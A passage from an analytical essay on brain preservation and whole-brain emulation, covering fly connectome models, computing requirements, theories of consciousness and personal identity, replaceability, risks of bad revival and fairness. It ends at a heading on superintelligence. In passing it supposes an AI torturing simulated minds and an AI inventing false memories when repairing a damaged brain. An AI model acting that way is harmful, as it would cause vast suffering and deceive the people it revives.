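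Such rules would be enough if fixed tissue shows everything distinctive about a person's brain, but not if neurons that behaved differently in life can look identical after fixation. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 apparently saw this as a real danger, since recordings from the same animal raised their estimates considerably.

An emulated brain would also need a body, real or virtual, to supply its senses and carry out its movements. Some control of movement lies outside the brain. Finch reports in *Scientists mapped a fruit fly's 160,000 neurons* that another fly map, published in June 2026, shows that the legs do not need a signal from the brain for each step. Song says Nectome stores whole bodies partly because the human spinal cord is complex. But people who lose limbs or eyes keep their memories, so a generic body might be enough if the emulated brain could adapt to it. Adapting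 requires learning, and no whole-brain model yet learns as an animal does.

### How well wiring predicts activity

The strongest evidence that wiring goes a long way comes from a fly model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. They took more than 127,000 neurons from the female fly map and gave each of them the same simple behaviour, known as leaky integrate-and-fire. In its basic form, a neuron's voltage *V* follows the equation:

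*τ* d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *RI*

Here *I* is the current arriving from other neurons, *R* is the membrane's resistance, *V*₀ is the resting voltage, and *τ* sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Shiu's team set the effect of one neuron on another by multiplying the number of synapses between them by a plus or minus sign, based on the predicted signalling chemical, and by one constant used for the whole brain.

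That number was the only value they fitted to data. They chose it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 pulses a second made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies, mainly for feeding and for grooming the antennae. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct. They also used the model to find that one little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

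The model's success is impressive because, with only one adjustable number, it had little room to fit the answers in advance. But it left out gap junctions and most chemical signalling, and its neurons were silent unless stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active. Its successes were also in circuits that biologists already understood well. One commenter on *Less Dead* who looked into the work called the 91% figure "pretty misleading", but did not claim the expertise to be sure.

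Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. They took the wiring from partial maps and set the unknown values by training the network to detect motion in film clips. The trained network reproduced known features of real visual neurons, such as a preference for movement in one direction, without being fitted to recordings of those neurons. Its performance depended heavily on correct wiring and correct signs (whether each connection excites or inhibits). By contrast, Cowley and colleagues trained a model of fly courtship on behaviour without a wiring map, and its predictions had a correlation of only 35% with recorded neural responses. The models did different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable.

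Both wiring-based models reproduce abilities that nearly all flies share. Evolution has built feeding, grooming and motion detection into the layout of the brain, so it makes sense that the layout predicts them. The memories a preserved person hopes to keep come from experience instead, and may depend on small differences in strength between synapses that look much alike. Neither model was tested on whether it could reproduce something one particular fly had learned.

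The worm is a less encouraging case. Researchers have had its wiring map since 1986 and have built models that reproduce some of its movements, but there is still no good emulation of its 302 neurons. Schons blames a shortage of recordings. The worm twists too fast for microscopes to follow, and the best experiments have captured only about half of its neurons, in animals held still. That shortage is enough to explain the delay, but it is a problem for preservation because a preserved brain cannot provide recordings of activity.

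### The fly in a virtual body

In March 2026 Eon Systems announced that it had connected Shiu's model to a simulated fly body. The model received signals from the body's virtual eyes and antennae, and the company showed the fly walking and grooming. Some of those involved described the result as an upload.

Aurelia Song, who runs Nectome, helped found Eon and advises it. In the comments on *Less Dead*, she agrees that the fly is not a full upload and calls it a "partial upload". As she describes it, the software reads a rough direction of movement from the brain model and steers the body that way, much as a person controls a video game character. The simulation lacks the body's neurons because nobody had mapped them for that fly. The brain's connections stay fixed, so the virtual fly cannot learn.

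Kenneth Hayworth, whose name is on the new male fly map, publicly criticised the announcement as misleading. Song replied that Hayworth's tone was a little harsh and that he was judging a one-line social media post as if it were a scientific paper. Other commenters sided with Hayworth. One pointed out that Eon had promised "no hand-coded behaviors" on its website, although the walking and grooming movements came from ready-made routines in NeuroMechFly, a fly body built by another group. Another noted that this body can walk without a brain model.

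The critics have the better case. If the body can walk without the brain model, a video of it walking is very weak evidence that the brain model works. Song reasonably draws a more modest conclusion, that the success of such simple neurons is weak evidence that brains will be fairly easy to simulate and that much of the necessary detail can be read from their geometry. But that evidence comes from Shiu's 2024 experiments, and the body adds little to it.

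One commenter proposed a much better test. Researchers would teach a living fly one of the most complicated things a fly can learn, scan its brain, and check whether an emulation built from the scan retained what the fly had learned. To make the test relevant to preservation, they could build the emulation without any recordings from that fly.

### Computing power

When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap in 2008, nobody knew how much biological detail an emulation would need. They therefore estimated the computing power for several levels of detail, in arithmetic operations per second:

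| What the model represents | Operations per second for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons that fire | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10²² |
| The distribution of protein complexes inside cells | 10³⁰ |

The range is still about as wide, but computers are much more powerful. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, can perform about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, more than the roadmap's figure for firing neurons. Schons estimates that a human-scale emulation using the simplest kind of model neuron would take about 10¹⁹ operations a second, one to three petabytes of memory and 20,000 graphics processors. A mouse brain would need about 20 processors.

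Zanichelli and colleagues also consider a more detailed model, with five electrically separate parts in each neuron and synapses that weaken or strengthen over seconds. In theory, this model would still fit on the largest recent AI clusters. But neither of their models includes long-term changes in synapses, so a person emulated with either one could not form new memories after waking up. Adding long-term learning would require an unknown amount of additional computing power.

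Moving data is now a bigger constraint than arithmetic. Peak computing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed of connections between chips has grown 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, those rates would multiply computing speed by about 59,000 and connection speed by about 29. Simulated neurons have to exchange signals constantly, so processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

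A team at Fudan University in China encountered this problem when it simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. It was also far from a copy of anyone's brain, because the researchers inferred its wiring from brain scans, which cannot show single cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as it should have had.

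Even so, the model's activity correlated at 0.75 with real scans across the cortex. A model with largely guessed wiring can evidently match coarse measurements quite well, so engineers would need stricter tests for a human emulation. They can compare a zebrafish model's predictions with the recorded activity of each neuron, but they would have no such recordings for a preserved person and would have to rely on behaviour and on what relatives or diaries could confirm.

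Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because their makers will combine data from many brains. He considers emulating a particular person, with their memories and personality, more speculative. His date of the late 2040s, much earlier than the neuroscientists' median of 2125, is therefore for a generic emulation, which would not revive anybody.

### What advanced AI could and could not recover

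Supporters of preservation can reply that future engineers will have far better tools. AI already does most of the tracing in brain maps, and a more capable system might design better microscopes, automate the remaining proofreading, and work out how structure determines activity. It might also detect signs in the tissue that no person would notice. The LICONN team trained software to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the shape of the tissue alone, and its predictions were accurate on images it had not seen before.

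Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it has software. Chemicals take time to soak into tissue, microscopes take time to build, and animal experiments can run only as fast as the animals behave. This is a good argument against expecting human emulation in the next few years. It is a weaker argument against preservation, because a brain can be stored until emulation is possible, although its custodian is more likely to fail over a longer period.

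Better tools cannot recover information that is gone. Let *S* be the state of the brain in life and *D* be what remains of it in storage. Information theory shows that for any way *f* of analysing the remains,

*I*(*S*; *f*(*D*)) ≤ *I*(*S*; *D*)

where *I* is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. In other words, no analysis, even by a superintelligence, can extract more about the original brain than the remains still contain.

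The limit is less strict than it may sound, because the same information often survives in more than one place, as the protein predictions show. General knowledge of human brains could also fill in features that everyone shares. Neither would help recover a detail that was unique to one person and left no surviving trace.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent a plausible one. An AI that repaired a damaged brain by guessing could similarly give the emulation false memories, which the emulation could not tell from real ones.

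## Whether an emulation would be the same person

Premise 5 holds that an emulation built from a preserved brain would be the person, or at least a mind worth having. Any such emulation would probably insist that it was the person, even if some of its memories were false, so its word cannot settle the matter. There are three separate questions: whether the emulation would behave like the person, whether it would be conscious (whether being it would feel like anything), and whether it would be that person or somebody new.

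How closely an emulation behaved like the original person would depend on the accuracy of the scan and the model. Even if it behaved exactly like them, it could feel nothing, or it could be conscious and still be someone else.

### Whether it would be conscious

Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. If they are right, an accurate enough emulation would be conscious. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers defends this view by imagining that surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with silicon parts. Each part responds to signals exactly as the neuron it replaced did, so the man's behaviour never changes. By the end he has no neurons left, and his consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed.

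Chalmers imagines replacing a man's neurons one by one with artificial parts that function identically, and asks what would happen if he lost consciousness along the way. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have taken him from full consciousness to none. If it faded, he would at some point have dim experiences while sincerely reporting vivid ones. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, describes such a man at a basketball game, who calls the uniforms bright red when he sees only a tepid pink. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe and concludes that the man would stay conscious. An emulation with the same functional organisation should then be conscious too, however it was made. The argument assumes a perfect functional copy, so it gives less support to the claim that an incomplete emulation would be conscious.

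John Searle held the opposing view that consciousness is a product of the brain's biology, which a program can only simulate. In his "Chinese Room", a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for the symbols. His answers are good, but he doesn't understand the questions or the answers. The comparison is weaker for an emulation, which would copy the brain's inner workings as well as its answers. Searle replied that the man could instead operate water pipes connected like a Chinese speaker's neurons, and he still would not understand Chinese. Functionalists answer that the whole system might understand it even though the man does not.

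Mogensen shows how someone with a biological view could resist the replacement argument. Suppose an experience is a particular pattern of activity across a whole brain. As silicon replaces neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that the thing producing it is a brain. Partway through, there would be no fact about whether the man still had his original experience, and he would definitely have no other experience. His consciousness would then not switch off at one neuron or turn into a dim experience that he misreported. This makes the biological view consistent but gives no independent reason to believe it.

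Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to physical causes and effects inside a system. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much the parts do together beyond what they do separately. Supporters conclude that a perfect emulation on an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness, because the chips' physical connections are nothing like a brain's. The same emulation might be conscious on hardware with circuits physically connected like neurons. Supporters must therefore accept that two systems could give identical reports of their experiences when only one of them had any, the kind of mismatch Chalmers finds incredible.

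Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, describe a possible experiment in which surgeons would replace tissue involved in consciousness with chips and see whether the patients reported that anything was missing. Their reports could expose a bad chip. But a chip that copied the tissue's signals perfectly would lead to the same reports whether or not experience had disappeared, so a normal report would prove little.

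### Two emulations and one repaired brain

Suppose technicians preserve the brain of a woman called Anna. A century later, engineers scan it destructively and start two emulations, A and B, on separate computers. Both are conscious and remember her life. In another version, doctors repair the brain biologically instead of scanning it.

On the psychological view of identity, Anna survives as whoever has mental states that resemble hers and result from them in the right way. A single emulation could meet this condition, but Olson explains in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* why two would be a problem. If emulations A and B are both Anna, then A must be B. But they are two people, since one can be bored while the other is asleep, and nothing about their origins gives either a better claim to be Anna.

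The usual answer is that a person survives only if psychological continuity does not branch. If only A existed, A would be Anna, but once B also exists, neither is. Olson finds this arbitrary, because B has no effect on A. A stored scan makes the problem worse, because engineers could start B fifty years after A. Anna might then have lived for fifty years as A and ceased to exist because B was started in another building. The "closest continuer" view, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, has a similar problem when A and B are equally closely related to Anna.

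Olson adds a puzzle about copies, in which a British society wants a replica of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to question about his work, and an Austrian society wants to bring back the man himself. Both have the same brain scan, and nothing they could do differently would give one a replica and the other the original. Olson thinks these puzzles are symptoms of a deeper problem, since they also arise for teleportation.

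Other theorists hold that a person survives only if the same brain continues to support their mental life. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, calls this arguably the standard view. Destructive scanning destroys the brain, so on this view neither of the two emulations would be Anna, and nor would a single one.

On the bodily view, Anna is a human organism and lasts only as long as that organism lives. An emulation therefore could not be Anna, and a repaired body might not be either. If the organism ended when she died, doctors might be making a new one out of her remains. Some defenders of the view think an organism lasts as long as its brain does, but they would still have to decide whether a chemically fixed brain, which cannot function, is enough.

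Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that survival can matter without identity. If Anna has two successors, A and B, neither is identical to her, but both have the psychological relation to her that makes ordinary survival worth caring about. On his view, having two successors is no worse than surviving.

A more recent theory, branching identity, holds that Anna's consciousness continues in both emulations, which then lead separate lives. Its supporters cite split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of the brain. In some tests each half seems to have its own awareness, and people who lose one half still seem to be themselves. Researchers disagree about how many minds a split-brain patient has, so this is weak evidence. The theory also has to explain how A and B can both be Anna without being each other. If "continues in" does not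 mean "is identical to", the theory is hard to distinguish from Parfit's.

| View | One emulation | Two emulations | Repaired brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological, no branching | Anna survives | Neither is Anna | Anna survives |
| Brain continuity | Not Anna | Neither is Anna | Anna survives if it is still the same brain |
| Bodily | Not Anna | Neither is Anna | Doubtful |
| Parfit | What matters survives | What matters survives in both | What matters survives |
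| Branching identity | Anna survives | Anna continues in both | Anna survives |

Most of these objections, like the doubts about consciousness, apply only to emulation. The bodily view is the main objection to preservation, though how the brain is repaired also matters. Weber argues that an object persists only if its earlier states cause its later ones from within. On this view, if someone gathered the scattered matter of a lost Michelangelo statue and arranged it as before, the result would be a replica. A fixed brain stays in one piece, so mending it bit by bit seems more like restoring a damaged statue. Taking the brain apart and rebuilding it from a digital record would be closer to making a replica.

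### Gradual replacement and copying

Chalmers also uses gradual replacement to argue that uploading could preserve identity. If surgeons replaced 1% of a man's brain each month, no single operation seems likely to kill him, so he should survive all hundred. The surgeons could then do the operations over hours, minutes or seconds, and finally replace the whole brain at once. It is hard to say why only that last increase in speed would be fatal.

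Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that either both methods preserve the person or neither does. They think any cut-off between the two would be arbitrary, whether based on the speed of replacement or the distance between the old brain and the new one. Wiley is a fellow of the Brain Preservation Foundation and Koene founded Carboncopies, so both have a stake in the answer.

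Weber replies that speed matters because new parts need time to become part of the object. In his simplified example, an object has 100 parts, and a new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part is replaced per unit, 97% of the object consists of established parts after ten units. If ten parts are replaced per unit, 70% does. If all the parts are replaced at once, none are established, so nothing of the original is left to bring about the next state.

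This is a good reason to treat the methods differently if people persist in the way ordinary objects do. Weber accepts that it leaves either a sharp cut-off or cases with no definite answer about whether the person survived. Someone would have to repair a preserved person's brain before gradually replacing it, because the new parts have to join a working brain. Chalmers mentions reactivation followed by gradual uploading as one possibility.

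### The charge of bad philosophy

In *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, Hayworth (2010) argues that people refuse uploading because they have a mistaken idea of the self. He imagines a man with a dangerous aneurysm whose surgeon offers an operation that would cool him and stop all communication between his neurons for an hour. The man decides that nobody could survive this, refuses, and dies. The operation later becomes a success. Hayworth expects later generations to see refusing uploading as the same mistake.

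Hayworth distinguishes a "point of view" self, which is what someone is experiencing at the moment, from a "memory" self, which includes their memories, skills and ways of perceiving. People feel that something unique to them is present in every experience. Hayworth compares this to the illusion of seeing the whole visual field sharply, when only a small area at the centre is sharp. He describes Clive Wearing, a man with severe brain damage who repeatedly wrote that he had just become conscious for the first time, yet seemed normal while playing the piano. Hayworth argues that if momentary experience can seem normal after such damage, what makes a person unique must lie in the memory self, which uploading would copy.

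The case is good evidence that people can lose a great deal of themselves without noticing, but it does not show that copying a memory self preserves the person. The aneurysm patient would have woken with the same brain, so his story supports biological repair more than emulation. A and B would also start with the same memory self, but hurting A would not hurt B, so what makes Anna distinctive may not be what makes her one particular person.

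Susan Schneider makes a similar point in a book excerpt in Nautilus, using Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. In the novel, Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays for a scan. An android receives his memories, but Jake leaves the scanner and still has the tumour. Schneider concludes that a person needs a continuous path through space and time as well as the right psychological pattern. She and Joseph Corabi are pessimistic about gradual destructive uploading too, because they think it raises the same problems.

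Hayworth accepts that a self can exist in several copies, so he can answer that Jake survived twice and that one survivor was unlucky. Jake's dismay is consistent with that answer too, so the story does not settle the dispute. Hayworth also concedes that science cannot determine which self people should identify with. This weakens his charge of bad philosophy, because someone who cares about keeping the same brain may have made no mistake about neuroscience.

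### Choosing without knowing which view is right

Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation would be the same person. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 34% favoured a psychological view of identity and 17% a biological one. Asked about a teleporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, 38% chose survival and 31% death. When the survey's organisers asked about uploading in 2020, about 54% chose death and 27% survival.

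Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility" about replacing parts of the brain. That is sensible advice for a healthy person. A dying person has less to lose, because if emulation is not survival, they die as they would have anyway. They may still lose money, or months of life if they die early to be preserved well.

Uncertainty matters more for the instructions a person leaves. On every view in the table, repair is at least as good as emulation, and one emulation is at least as good as two. Someone unsure which view is right could ask for repair if possible and otherwise for a single emulation. They might also ask their custodian to delay destructive scanning, because it would rule out repairing the original brain.

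Waiting for repair is risky because storage can fail. Suppose Anna thinks an emulation has a 70% chance of being conscious and, if conscious, a 70% chance of being her. She therefore puts her chance of survival at about 50% with emulation, and she puts it at 90% with repair. If the yearly risk of losing the brain is 1%, waiting for repair makes sense for at most about 58 years, even if repair is certain to arrive by then. If repair has only a 50% chance of arriving by then, and engineers would scan her if it didn't, the limit is about 33 years.

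### If the emulation is only a successor

If Anna does not survive, her emulation could still be a conscious person who remembers her life as if it were their own. Chalmers thinks the survival of an exact twin might be some consolation, but much worse than one's own survival.

Aims other than survival don't require the emulation to be the same person. A successor could finish Anna's research, advise her children or tell historians what she remembered, just as a replica of Wittgenstein could answer the British society's questions. It would also have a life of its own that could go well or badly, and it might have to accept that its childhood had happened to someone else. Whether its life would be worth more than any other new person's is a separate question.

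An emulation without consciousness could do much of the same work as a conscious one, and grieving relatives might not be able to tell the difference. But it would have no welfare, and its value would lie entirely in what it did for people.

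## The value and the dangers of reviving people

If Anna's emulation would have a good life, running it seems to do some good. But engineers could probably use the same computer to run a newly created mind whose life would be just as good. Whether they have any reason to choose Anna depends on whether it matters who is happy, or only how much happiness there is.

### Two views of a better outcome

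On the total view, the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for particular people who exist or will exist anyway.

Suppose a future society has room for one more person. It can revive Anna or, at the same cost, create someone new, Ben, and either would have a hundred good years. On the total view the choices are equally good, and if Ben would have 101 good years, the society should create him. On a person-affecting view it should revive Anna, because she loses a hundred years if it doesn't, whereas Ben loses nothing by never existing.

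Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, who argues for preservation in his book *The Future Loves You*, accepts that the strength of his case depends on this dispute. Commenting on the EA Forum as ariel zj, he calls preservation a "no-brainer" on the person-affecting view. He says that on a total view that counts only pleasure and suffering, persuading everyone not to mind death would do as much good as abolishing it, and replacing everyone with slightly happier strangers would be an improvement. He suspects that most people care whether they and their loved ones are replaced, which is probably true but doesn't show which view is right.

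The person-affecting case also depends on the emulation being Anna. If it is only a successor, Anna gains nothing from it, and the successor has no better claim to exist than Ben. Doubts about identity therefore weaken the argument most on the person-affecting view, where it is otherwise strongest.

### The replaceability objection

McKenzie's *Brain preservation to prevent involuntary death* (2022) suggests that a revived person might gain 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), or years of life weighted by how good they are. The essay also quotes an objection from Nuño Sempere, who suggests that by then the population may be as large as resources allow. In full, the objection is:

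1. A society that can revive people will also be able to create new people at will.
2. It will create as many as its resources allow, so each person it revives will take the place of a new one.
3. The new person's life would be at least as long and as good.
4. An outcome is better only if it contains a larger sum of wellbeing.

Revival therefore adds nothing. In the comments, McKenzie concedes that "nearly all" of the QALYs depend on the assumption that extending a life is better than replacing it with a new one.

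The second premise is a prediction that could be wrong. A society might prefer to stay well below its limits, perhaps because it has doubts about creating people who cannot consent to being born. A revived person would then add to the total. McKenzie also replies that emulation or settlement on other planets would relieve any shortage of space. But that would only raise the limit, and a society that filled the extra space would face the same choice.

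Another reply is that Anna had plans and asked to be brought back, while Ben wants nothing before he exists. If it is bad for people's wishes to go unfulfilled, leaving Anna in storage is a loss that creating Ben doesn't make up for. This is the best reply to the objection, though it won't persuade someone who thinks only pleasure and suffering count.

McKenzie puts more weight on the harm that death does to relationships. One commenter replied that by the time revival is possible, most of a preserved person's friends and relatives will be dead or also in preservation. The main comfort would come earlier, when dying people and their families could hope to meet again. This is a reason to offer preservation but a weak reason to revive anyone, because the hope would comfort them just as much if it were false.

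Preserved people would also know things that no new person could. Shaw (2009), in *Cryoethics*, suggests that they might contribute skills or serve as a "living time capsule", but he considers this a minor argument. Historians could learn a lot from the first hundred people revived from the 2020s and much less from the millionth.

Another commenter on McKenzie's essay asked whether the objection would also make it pointless to save people from malaria, since their deaths leave room for others. At present it would not, because although parents who lose a child to malaria sometimes have another, these births make up for only some of the deaths. The parents' grief is also a loss in itself, so someone who holds the total view can support bed nets and still see little value in revival. The comparison is more troubling for medicine in the future society. If every place there were in demand, a hospital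 would have no reason, apart from the distress to others, to cure a patient it could replace at the same cost. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to reject the fourth premise.

*Is there a hedonistic utilitarian case for Cryonics?*, a discussion post on the EA Forum, observes that most people who promote cryonics are not utilitarians, and that most utilitarians do not promote it. Part of the reason may be the replaceability objection, of which the overpopulation objection is a cruder version. Biostasis complains that critics raise overpopulation against cryonics but never against patients who want ordinary treatment. In *Dying to Live*, Buben (2023) prefers the reply that living people have no duty to die to make room for others, especially others who do not yet exist. That reply defends Anna's choice to be preserved, but it doesn't show that a later society has a duty to spend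 its resources on reviving her.

### Whether death gives life meaning

Some people think a longer life would not be worth having because death gives life meaning. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Uploading the brain to live forever might work*, Zeleznikow-Johnston dismisses this idea in his book as "palliative philosophy", meaning that it comforts people about something they can't change. The description of his 2024 Royal Institution lecture, reposted by Lifeboat Foundation (2025), compares the idea with surgeons' former belief that pain was good for their patients.

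The comparison suggests why people might believe the idea even if it were false, but doesn't show that it is false. A deadline may push people to finish things and to value their time. A stronger answer is that revival would postpone death without abolishing it, and the deadline needn't fall at around 80 for life to have meaning. Shaw makes a similar point about boredom. A future society that could offer endless life would presumably offer it to everyone, so the risk of boredom is an objection to immortality, not to cryonics.

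*Is death bad?* (2018) argues only that people should be able to choose to postpone death, perhaps indefinitely. It rejects compulsory immortality and recalls the Cumaean Sibyl, to whom Apollo gave a long life without lasting youth. This narrower claim avoids most of the objection from meaning, but it depends on revived people being free to end their lives.

### Waking into a trap

Shaw argues for cryonics with a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet because the reward could be infinite and the sacrifice is small. If cryonics works, the client gains years of life, perhaps endless ones. If it fails, the client has lost some money but won't be alive to regret it. *The case for cryonics* (Moen, 2015) similarly argues that even a small chance of success can be enough to justify cryonics, because burial and cremation make death certain.

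Both arguments compare revival with death and assume that revival is better. Story (2022), in *Cryonics*, challenges the assumption with what he calls the Trap Objection. A person is in a trap if their life has permanently stopped being worth living and they have lost the ability to end it. Death without preservation can't lead there, but revival might. Story describes four ways:

- Preservation damages a woman's brain, and technology keeps her alive for centuries with severe dementia.
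- A man cannot adapt to the society he wakes in, which forbids suicide and is able to prevent it.
- Researchers study one of the few survivors from the 21st century by cruel methods, and she is too valuable for them to let her die.
- A company runs an emulation in a virtual world at 1,000 times normal speed and forbids it to stop, because its activity earns money. Fifty years on the company's clock are 50,000 years of depression for the emulation.

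The first two cases have partial answers. Minerva and Sandberg (2017), in *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia*, argue that waking with no memories would be much like amnesia, and that the new person would presumably have a life worth living. That may be true of lost memories, but severe dementia also takes away the ability to form new memories and to enjoy much else. On loneliness, Shaw points out that friends may be preserved too, that revived people can make new ones, and that many would prefer a friendless life to none. Minerva (2021), in *Cryonics*, raises a harder problem. Future humans may have improved their minds or bodies to suit their world, and a revived person without those improvements might find life there unbearable.

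Minerva also suggests that future people may have no interest in reviving strangers. In that case, nobody would wake the preserved people, and they would be no worse off than if they had died. The danger comes from people who would revive them for their own purposes.

Emulation gives such people far more power over a revived person than they would have if the body were repaired. The owner of the computer could make a thousand copies of Anna, put them to work and, if any refused, restart them from an earlier saved state. An emulation can't run away, and deleting one copy doesn't help the others. If the extra copies are new people, the simplest person-affecting view gives no reason against creating them, however miserable they would be. Anyone who holds a person-affecting view therefore needs to add that it is bad to create a life of suffering, even though failing to create a happy life harms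 nobody.

### Consent and safeguards

Preserved people have at least asked to be revived, whereas no one can ask to be born. But patients normally agree to a particular treatment after a doctor explains its risks, and they can change their minds. Anna would be agreeing to an unknown procedure, carried out by people not yet born, and she could not withdraw while in storage. Minerva and Sandberg call dying this way a "radical surrender of control to future generations", and suggest that this may be one reason so few people sign up.

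If her emulation is a successor rather than Anna herself, the consent is even weaker, because Anna gave it on behalf of somebody else. Agreeing to one revival also does not mean agreeing to a thousand copies, even though every copy would remember signing the consent form.

Nectome tries to give its clients some control. As *Less Dead* describes, they can restrict how anyone revives them and can ask for cremation if the company is about to lose custody of their bodies. There are several ways these instructions could fail even if the company kept its word for as long as it existed:

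- Cremation destroys a brain but not a scan. Once someone has made a digital copy, they can duplicate it and hide it.
- A later society might regard preserved people as patients. It could then treat cremating them as killing and forbid it.
- A client may ask to wait until 1,000 others have been uploaded and liked it. Whoever runs those emulations could publish only the favourable reports, or alter the emulations to make them content.
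- Somebody has to enforce the instructions, and the people who wrote them cannot go to court.

Story gives little weight to providers' assurances because the people now making them will probably be dead before revival is possible, and the world may have changed a great deal by then.

Neither of Nectome's options addresses what happens after a client wakes. The most direct protection against a trap would be a right to stop. A client could ask that a single emulation be run briefly at first and then choose whether to continue. This would help if the emulation's keepers meant well but misjudged what it wanted, though it would do little against an owner who profited from keeping it running.

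### When a small risk can dominate

Minerva and Sandberg treat preservation before a natural death as a gamble with quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Their rule is that the gamble is rational if the years a patient gives up, divided by the years they could gain, are less than the probability of success. With a 1% chance of ten more good years, a patient should give up at most a tenth of a QALY, which might be a month or more for someone near death. They also say that a 1% chance of 80 years would justify risking up to 8 years, but their rule gives 0.8. They think preservation after a natural death is always worth the gamble, since the patient has nothing left to lose.

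That leaves out bad revivals. Let *p* be the chance of a good revival lasting *G* years and *q* the chance of a trap lasting *B* years. If a year of suffering is *w* times as bad as a good year is good, the expected value of preservation is

*pG* − *qwB*

Suppose *p* is 5% and the trap is Story's 50,000 years. The table gives the chance of a trap that would cancel out the whole benefit:

| Length of a good revival | If suffering counts equally (*w* = 1) | If it counts ten times as much (*w* = 10) |
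|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 0.008% | 0.0008% |
| 10,000 years | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50,000 years | 5% | 0.5% |

For someone who hopes for one more ordinary lifetime, a 1 in 12,500 chance of a very bad outcome after revival is enough to make preservation a bad bet, and nobody can show that the real chance is smaller.

Defenders can reply that the first row is unfair, because a technology that can prolong misery for 50,000 years can presumably prolong happiness for just as long. In the last row, preservation is worthwhile if good revivals are sufficiently more likely than traps. This is a good reply for someone who would value their forty-thousandth year as much as their fortieth, but not for someone who wants only a normal lifespan or who thinks no amount of happiness could make up for extreme suffering.

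The results of calculations like this can also depend on made-up numbers. Minerva and Sandberg warn that optimists could justify preservation at almost any probability by assuming a long enough life afterwards. They compare this to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a promised reward is so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to settle the decision. The same caution applies to imagined torments. Story doesn't estimate how likely a trap is, and he concludes only that preservation is not clearly a safe or good option.

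McKenzie makes a different argument, that preservation does not add to s-risks, the risks of suffering on a vast scale. An AI that wanted to torture human minds could simulate as many as it liked, whether or not anyone had been preserved. That is a reasonable answer about the total amount of suffering, but it doesn't reassure Anna, who wants to know whether she would be among the victims. It is also less convincing about an owner who is greedy rather than cruel, because using a scan of a skilled person might be cheaper than designing a mind from nothing.

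Another reply is that people alive at the time would face the same dangers, so the argument would also count against having children or living longer. But living people may have allies and legal rights, and most of them can still choose to die. Someone who fears the worst outcomes can reduce the risk by permitting biological repair but not emulation, though this lowers their chance of revival. It is also reasonable for such a person to refuse preservation altogether, even if they think it would probably work.

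### Fairness and old elites

According to Buben, whole-body preservation at Alcor costs $200,000, which most middle-class people could cover with life insurance for perhaps a few dollars a day. But premiums rise with age and poor health, so they are highest for the people likely to need preservation soonest, and many people could not afford a policy at all.

Unequal access is a common objection to new medicine. Minerva's *The Ethics of Cryonics* (2018) lists it among five kinds of objection that people also raised against in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which is now ordinary practice in most countries. But IVF soon produced healthy children, so its buyers knew they were paying for something that worked. If preservation works, the unfairness is a reason to extend it to more people rather than deny it to everyone. In *Cryonics for all?* (2020), Thau asks whether governments should subsidise,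 encourage or even require it, and argues that concern for people's autonomy supports such policies. A requirement would be hard to defend while bad revivals remain possible, because it would force people to take a risk they could reasonably refuse.

Money spent on preservation could instead help others. Shaw denies that it is selfish to spend one's heirs' inheritance on preservation, because if it works, the owner was never really dead and still needs the money. That answer assumes success, and if the chance of success is small, the heirs face a certain loss for the sake of an unlikely gain. Moen replies, according to Buben, that people often make questionable purchases that could never save their lives, and others generally accept their right to do so. This defends spending one's own money on preservation, but it doesn't justify charitable or public funding.

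Revival could also let the rich and powerful of one century keep their position in the next. By default, preserved people would lose most of what they own, since the law treats them as dead and their heirs inherit. Shaw expects that some would wake with no money and perhaps no useful skills. People who had put their wealth in trust would be the exception. At 3% a year above inflation, a trust would grow about 19-fold in a century (1.03¹⁰⁰ ≈ 19), though governments could tax or limit such trusts.

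Political power is a more serious concern. Many dictatorships have weakened when the dictator died, but an emulated ruler would not age and could fill the government with copies of himself. Preservation would add little to this danger once emulation existed, because a ruler still in power could be scanned without being stored first. A ruler preserved before then would depend on his successors to revive him, and they would have good reason not to.

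## Preservation as a reason to delay superintelligence

Roughly 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence could cure ageing and most diseases, each year without it would mean deaths it might have prevented. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to hurry, even at some risk of disaster. Supporters of preservation think it can weaken that reason. If people who die during the wait have a chance of revival, by repair or emulation, less is lost by waiting and caution becomes easier to defend.

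### Superintelligence as risky surgery

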